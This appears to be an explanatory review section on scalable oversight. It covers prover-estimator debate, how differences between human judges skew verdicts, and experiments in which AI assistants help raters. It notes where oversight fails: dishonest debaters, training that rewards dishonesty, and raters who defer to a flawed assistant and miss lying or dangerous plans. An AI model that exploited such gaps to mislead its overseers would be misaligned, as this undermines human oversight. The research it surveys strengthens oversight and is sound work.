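*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover (Alice), divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator (Bob), gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They debate that subclaim in the next round, and in the last round a person judges the claim that remains. Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she predicted and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction.

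Suppose Alice divides the flawed 1,000-step argument into ten parts. One part contains the flaw, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the whole argument is unsound, but that each part is 90% likely to be sound. These estimates are consistent, because he expects exactly one part to fail. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some part, she gains 0.1 points when the part is sound and loses 0.9 when it isn't:

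$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The opposite bet also averages zero. Alice can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate, and Bob doesn't have to locate it either.

An honest Alice must also be able to win. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must at some point either contradict his earlier estimates or present the human judge with a false one. The stakes grow each round, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses. This works only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρε. If ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

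If a conclusion depends on ten parts all being sound, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each part can become a 10% doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

The difference affects how many debates training needs. Suppose an argument has three levels with ten subclaims at each. In ordinary debate, a critic who guesses where the flaw is finds it about once in 1,000 attempts (10³). With ρ = 4, the new method needs on the order of 64 debates (4³) to give a useful signal. But if all the subclaims must hold, ρ is 10 and the method also needs about 1,000. Bob can defeat even a true argument of this kind by doubting each part slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this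 because their method then rejects a true conclusion instead of rewarding a false one.

The guarantee therefore leaves out many of the arguments that caused trouble in 2020. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the method, Barnes praised the theory but said it did not solve her original examples. She added that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, but a judge may be unable to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, just as developers may be unable to tell whether raters are.

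Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims, and Bob must know roughly what she knows. Irving says that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The proof concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about individual questions. The proof's bound on the computation Bob needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. Three researchers who later joined the project found an error in the original proof and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test any of this on language models.

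Debate also does not correct mistakes that human judges share. Irving's example is safety research done by AI systems, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

### When judges differ

The theory of debate treats the judge as one fixed procedure. In practice, a developer would use many people who differ in how well they check a claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for this by separating two error rates: how often a check accepts a false claim even when done correctly, and how often a person does the check incorrectly.

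Small differences between judges can affect the verdict more than whether the argument is sound. Suppose each judge checks one random step of a 1,000-step argument and recognises a flawed step 90% of the time, but a lenient judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps and a strict one rejects 3%.

| Judge | Rejects a fully sound argument | Rejects one with a single flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.00% | 1.09% |
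| Strict | 3.00% | 3.09% |

Replacing the lenient judge with the strict one changes the chance of rejection more than 20 times as much as the flaw does. If the developer assigns judges at random, this difference eventually averages out, but the flaw's effect would show clearly only after roughly 200,000 debates about each argument. If strict judges mostly handle one subject, more debates won't help, and training on the reward will lead the model to rate arguments about that subject as worse.

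Judges may also apply the rules differently. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so anyone caught in a clear lie should lose. If a debater with the better case makes one false statement about a detail, a judge who follows the rule strictly will vote against them, while a judge who weighs the whole case will vote for them. The team was also unsure what a judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. These differences become hidden context unless the developer records how each judge decided.

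After seeing poor judging, the OpenAI team required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions on a test correctly and to get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might already know the answers. Such screening matters because training rewards honesty only if the honest debater wins more than half the time. Suppose careful judges choose the honest debater 90% of the time and hurried ones 35% of the time. If 60% of judges are careful, the honest debater wins 68% of debates. If only 20% are careful, the honest debater wins 46% and training favours dishonesty, even though each kind of judge is as accurate as before. Majority votes by three random judges would raise the 68% to about 76% but lower the 46% to 44%.

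Carro and colleagues tested group verdicts by regrouping their human judges' answers. After a debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Both were well above the same groups' accuracy before the debate. But in roughly the same data, individual judges were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

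In this experiment, people's confidence helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Verdicts from people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. A developer could train on only these verdicts or give them more weight, but that would reward debaters for making judges feel certain. In the COVID-19 study, consultants tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

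## Raters assisted by AI: experiments on combining human and machine judgement

The developer can give each rater an AI assistant, which is simpler than setting up a debate. It can also collect answers from people and from an AI separately, then choose which to keep for each question. Researchers use the term "complementarity" when the combination is more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. On many tasks the AI is now more accurate than the people, so its accuracy is harder to exceed.

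### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and then ranked several critiques of each answer. CriticGPT learned from these rankings through RLHF. It caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

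Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped mainly by removing some of CriticGPT's reports of bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT also criticised some answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of these cases, contractors who read the criticism agreed that the problem was serious. Without criticism to read, a second contractor marked down "flawless" answers only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

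A more thorough review doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike, who worked on CriticGPT, described an experiment in which people judged whether code was correct without running it. People who used the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been chance. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether assisted ratings train a better policy, because that would have cost too much. They warned that critics might add consistent biases of their own to the labels. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to give its RLHF raters this kind of help.

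### A test on nine datasets

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers from nine datasets, which tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's verdict. More than 420 people without special expertise also answered questions, and the most common answer among three of them counted as the human verdict.

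The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others worked on subtasks delegated by GPT-5-mini, which split each question into about nine smaller ones, gave the person those where its confidence was below 80%, and combined its own work with the person's into a final answer.

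To choose between the human and the AI verdict, a developer needs to know how far to trust each. People and GPT-5-mini both stated their confidence, but such figures can be badly wrong, so Xu and colleagues calibrated them on 40% of the questions. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 70% of the time, calibration replaces 90% with 70%. Xu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts the confidence levels without reversing their order.

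They then tested three routing rules on the other 60% of the questions. The first keeps the AI's verdict unless the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, in which case it switches to the human verdict. The second switches only if the people's confidence is also above a separate threshold. The third switches only if the AI's confidence is below its threshold and no higher than the people's.

The researchers dropped one dataset because GPT-5-mini got nearly everything in it right, which left 952 test questions. People were right on 49.9% of them and the AI on 68.9%. On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time. The table gives the result of the best routing rule for each kind of help.

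| Help given to people | People alone, 122 hard questions | Combined with AI, 122 hard questions | Combined with AI, all 952 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.8% | 69.3% |
| AI's top two answers | 38.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| Delegated subtasks | 29.5% | 39.7% | 69.2% |

The best combination beat the AI by 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the study can't show whether the gain is real. On the hard questions, the lead was five questions out of 122. Picking the best of three combination rules after seeing the results also makes the combinations look slightly better than they are.

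According to the paper's text, both kinds of help made people more accurate, but its figures show that delegation made them less accurate. The drop came from the 17 deception questions, where people got none right with delegation and nine right without help. On the other 105 questions, delegation was slightly ahead, with 36 right against 34. GPT-5-mini had divided the conversations by subject matter, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks was to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People did their subtasks well, but the subtasks didn't address the question they needed to answer, as can happen with a tree of sub-questions. A single rater who read the whole conversation would at least have known what to look for.

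### When a combination beats the AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a clearer gain at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. When the researchers used the human verdict only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. That figure is slightly inflated because they chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences.

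The gain from any such routing is

$$\text{gain} = s\,(h - a)$$

where $s$ is the share of questions that go to people, and $h$ and $a$ are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those questions. For the fact-checker, $s$ was 14.6%, $h$ was 71.3% and $a$ was 60.5%, which gives a gain of about 1.6 points.

Routing questions to people by the AI's confidence can therefore improve accuracy only if people and the AI make different mistakes, so that people do better on some questions even if they are worse overall. The confidence scores must also identify those questions. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people were slightly less accurate than GPT-5-mini even where it was least confident, so giving them all those questions would have lowered accuracy. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether it was right. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of all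 questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy, but the confidence scores could not identify those questions.

Routing did work on one of the nine datasets, which contained factual questions that people could answer by searching the web. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which is only three questions out of 180. The gain was the same in Jain and colleagues' experiment on a similar task.

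### Help that discourages corrections

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when one's own would have been better. In Xu and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but the evidence for that is weak because people did no worse where the AI was wrong.

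Jain and colleagues gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the hard sentences, and they did find harm. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the fact-checker was right and worse when it was wrong, and overall they gained little or nothing. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from web pages improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and they did no worse on the rest.

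*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) asked 416 people 3,957 questions, many of them about safety, such as whether an AI was lying or whether its plan was dangerous. Unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so sending each question to whichever of the two would get it right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

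When people could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so they could correct Sonnet on only about 7% of all questions, down from 12.7%. They also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans, 81.2% compared with 89.7% without help.

A revised form of delegation, using Gemini, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. But people's accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The AI filled in most of the subtasks, so people mainly reviewed its answers.

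Shi and colleagues also tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after the results were known, the pairs scored on average 0.3 points below the better partner alone. Some of the losses from assistance may have occurred because the assistants could not search the web, while the models in the comparison could on two of the datasets. The researchers caution that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted groups don't prove that assistance caused the differences.

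Assistance can also distort the confidence that routing depends on. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to check answers that an AI agent had found on the web. Each person used both an ordinary record of the agent's steps and a new interface that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, and linked each to the relevant step.

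| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. With so few people, the rise in false confidence is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to very large. If the rise is real, a routing rule that favours confident raters would select some of their worst mistakes. Shi and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Raters with delegated subtasks were more confident, so the routing rule selected their answers more often, and the combined result was 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, though that difference could also be due to chance.

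### When every rater has the same assistant

Other people may outvote a single rater who trusts a faulty assistant, but if thousands of raters use the same assistant, they share its mistakes, just as raters who secretly copy one chatbot do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a new form of social influence, because many people consult one source privately. Developers often keep raters apart to protect their independence, but that doesn't stop a shared assistant from influencing them all.

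If the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.05, the raters are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of raters. If a shared assistant raises the correlation to 0.5, they are equivalent to about 2.

AI assistance can make each rater more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose raters answer questions with two options, and that without assistance each is right 75% of the time and makes independent mistakes. A majority of five is then right about 90% of the time, and a majority of 25 more than 99%. If they all adopt the verdicts of an assistant that is right 85% of the time, the majority is also right 85% of the time, regardless of how many people vote. Agreement rises too. Five unaided raters would all agree on only 24% of questions, while the assisted raters agree on every one. A developer who monitors only individual accuracy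 and agreement would see both improve and could miss the decline in the majority's accuracy.

Xu and colleagues' figures suggest that something like this happened. On the 122 hard questions, people without help were right 28.4% of the time individually and 35.2% when three people's answers were combined. For people who had seen the AI's top two answers, combining raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%. Voting would add this little if the assisted people tended to make the same mistakes, though 122 questions are too few to be sure. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, voting raised the accuracy of raters who saw only search results and quotations from 75.1% to 84.5%, so those raters evidently still made many independent mistakes.

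*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides more direct evidence about agreement. Groups of five people labelled short texts. All five agreed on 8% of the texts without help, but on 38% when the software had already highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels. The majority's labels also moved towards GPT-4's. Because the task was subjective, no answer key could show whether the labels had become worse, and a developer collecting preferences has the same difficulty.

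Agreement is normally a reasonable sign of quality. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that it can indicate a correct answer when individuals do better than chance. But agreement can mislead even when people don't share an assistant. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered questions about how an AI had reached its conclusions. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time.

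If an assistant overlooks a kind of security flaw, raters will give high scores to code that contains it, and the policy may learn to write more such code. A careful programmer working without the assistant might notice the flaw, but a filter for outliers could remove that programmer's ratings.

### Keeping some judgements independent

One remedy is to have raters record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues suggest this because earlier research found that it can reduce over-reliance, but they did not test it. In their study, people who saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected the model on about 220 fewer questions than people who did not. A record of first answers could preserve such corrections even if raters later revised their answers, and the developer could use it to see how often the AI changes people's minds, and in which direction.

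Recording raters' answers both before and after they see the AI's help takes longer, however, and raters who know help is coming may rush the first answer. They may also stick to it, since people often overvalue their own estimates and undervalue advice, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

Giving raters different assistants would probably achieve less. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. If 100 raters simply copied their assistants, half using one model and half the other, the effective number of raters would be 1.25, compared with 1 if they all used the same model. Even with many assistants whose errors were this correlated, it could not exceed about 1.7. *More Isn't Always Better* warns that people shown several AI answers may conform to the majority. Different assistants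 may be more useful for identifying questions to send to people working without help, because the developer can select those on which the assistants disagree.

The best evidence supports having some raters continue to work without AI, because a developer who tests the assistant once and then gives it to everyone would not notice if it stopped helping. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test of unaided raters after the group had gained experience, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate.

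The later test also casts some doubt on the team's best result, the 91.3% accuracy reached by combining the AI with raters who saw search results and quotations. That was two points more than with unaided raters, but the assisted raters worked later than the unaided ones, and some may have taken part before. When the more experienced raters worked unaided, the combination reached 90.3%, so practice could explain about half of the gain.

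The sample of labels from unassisted raters can be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, a developer needs roughly 1,100 labels from assisted raters and as many from unassisted ones. The unassisted labels would make up less than 3% of a dataset with 40,000 pairs. But someone has to establish the right answer for every label in both samples. Otherwise the developer can learn only whether the assistant changes people's ratings, not whether it improves them.

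Unaided raters are also a poor check on work that is too hard for them. On Xu and colleagues' hard questions, their majority answer was right barely a third of the time, so a disagreement with assisted raters would be weak evidence of which group was right. Specialists could check a sample of such questions, but they would need to record at least a first judgement without the same assistant.
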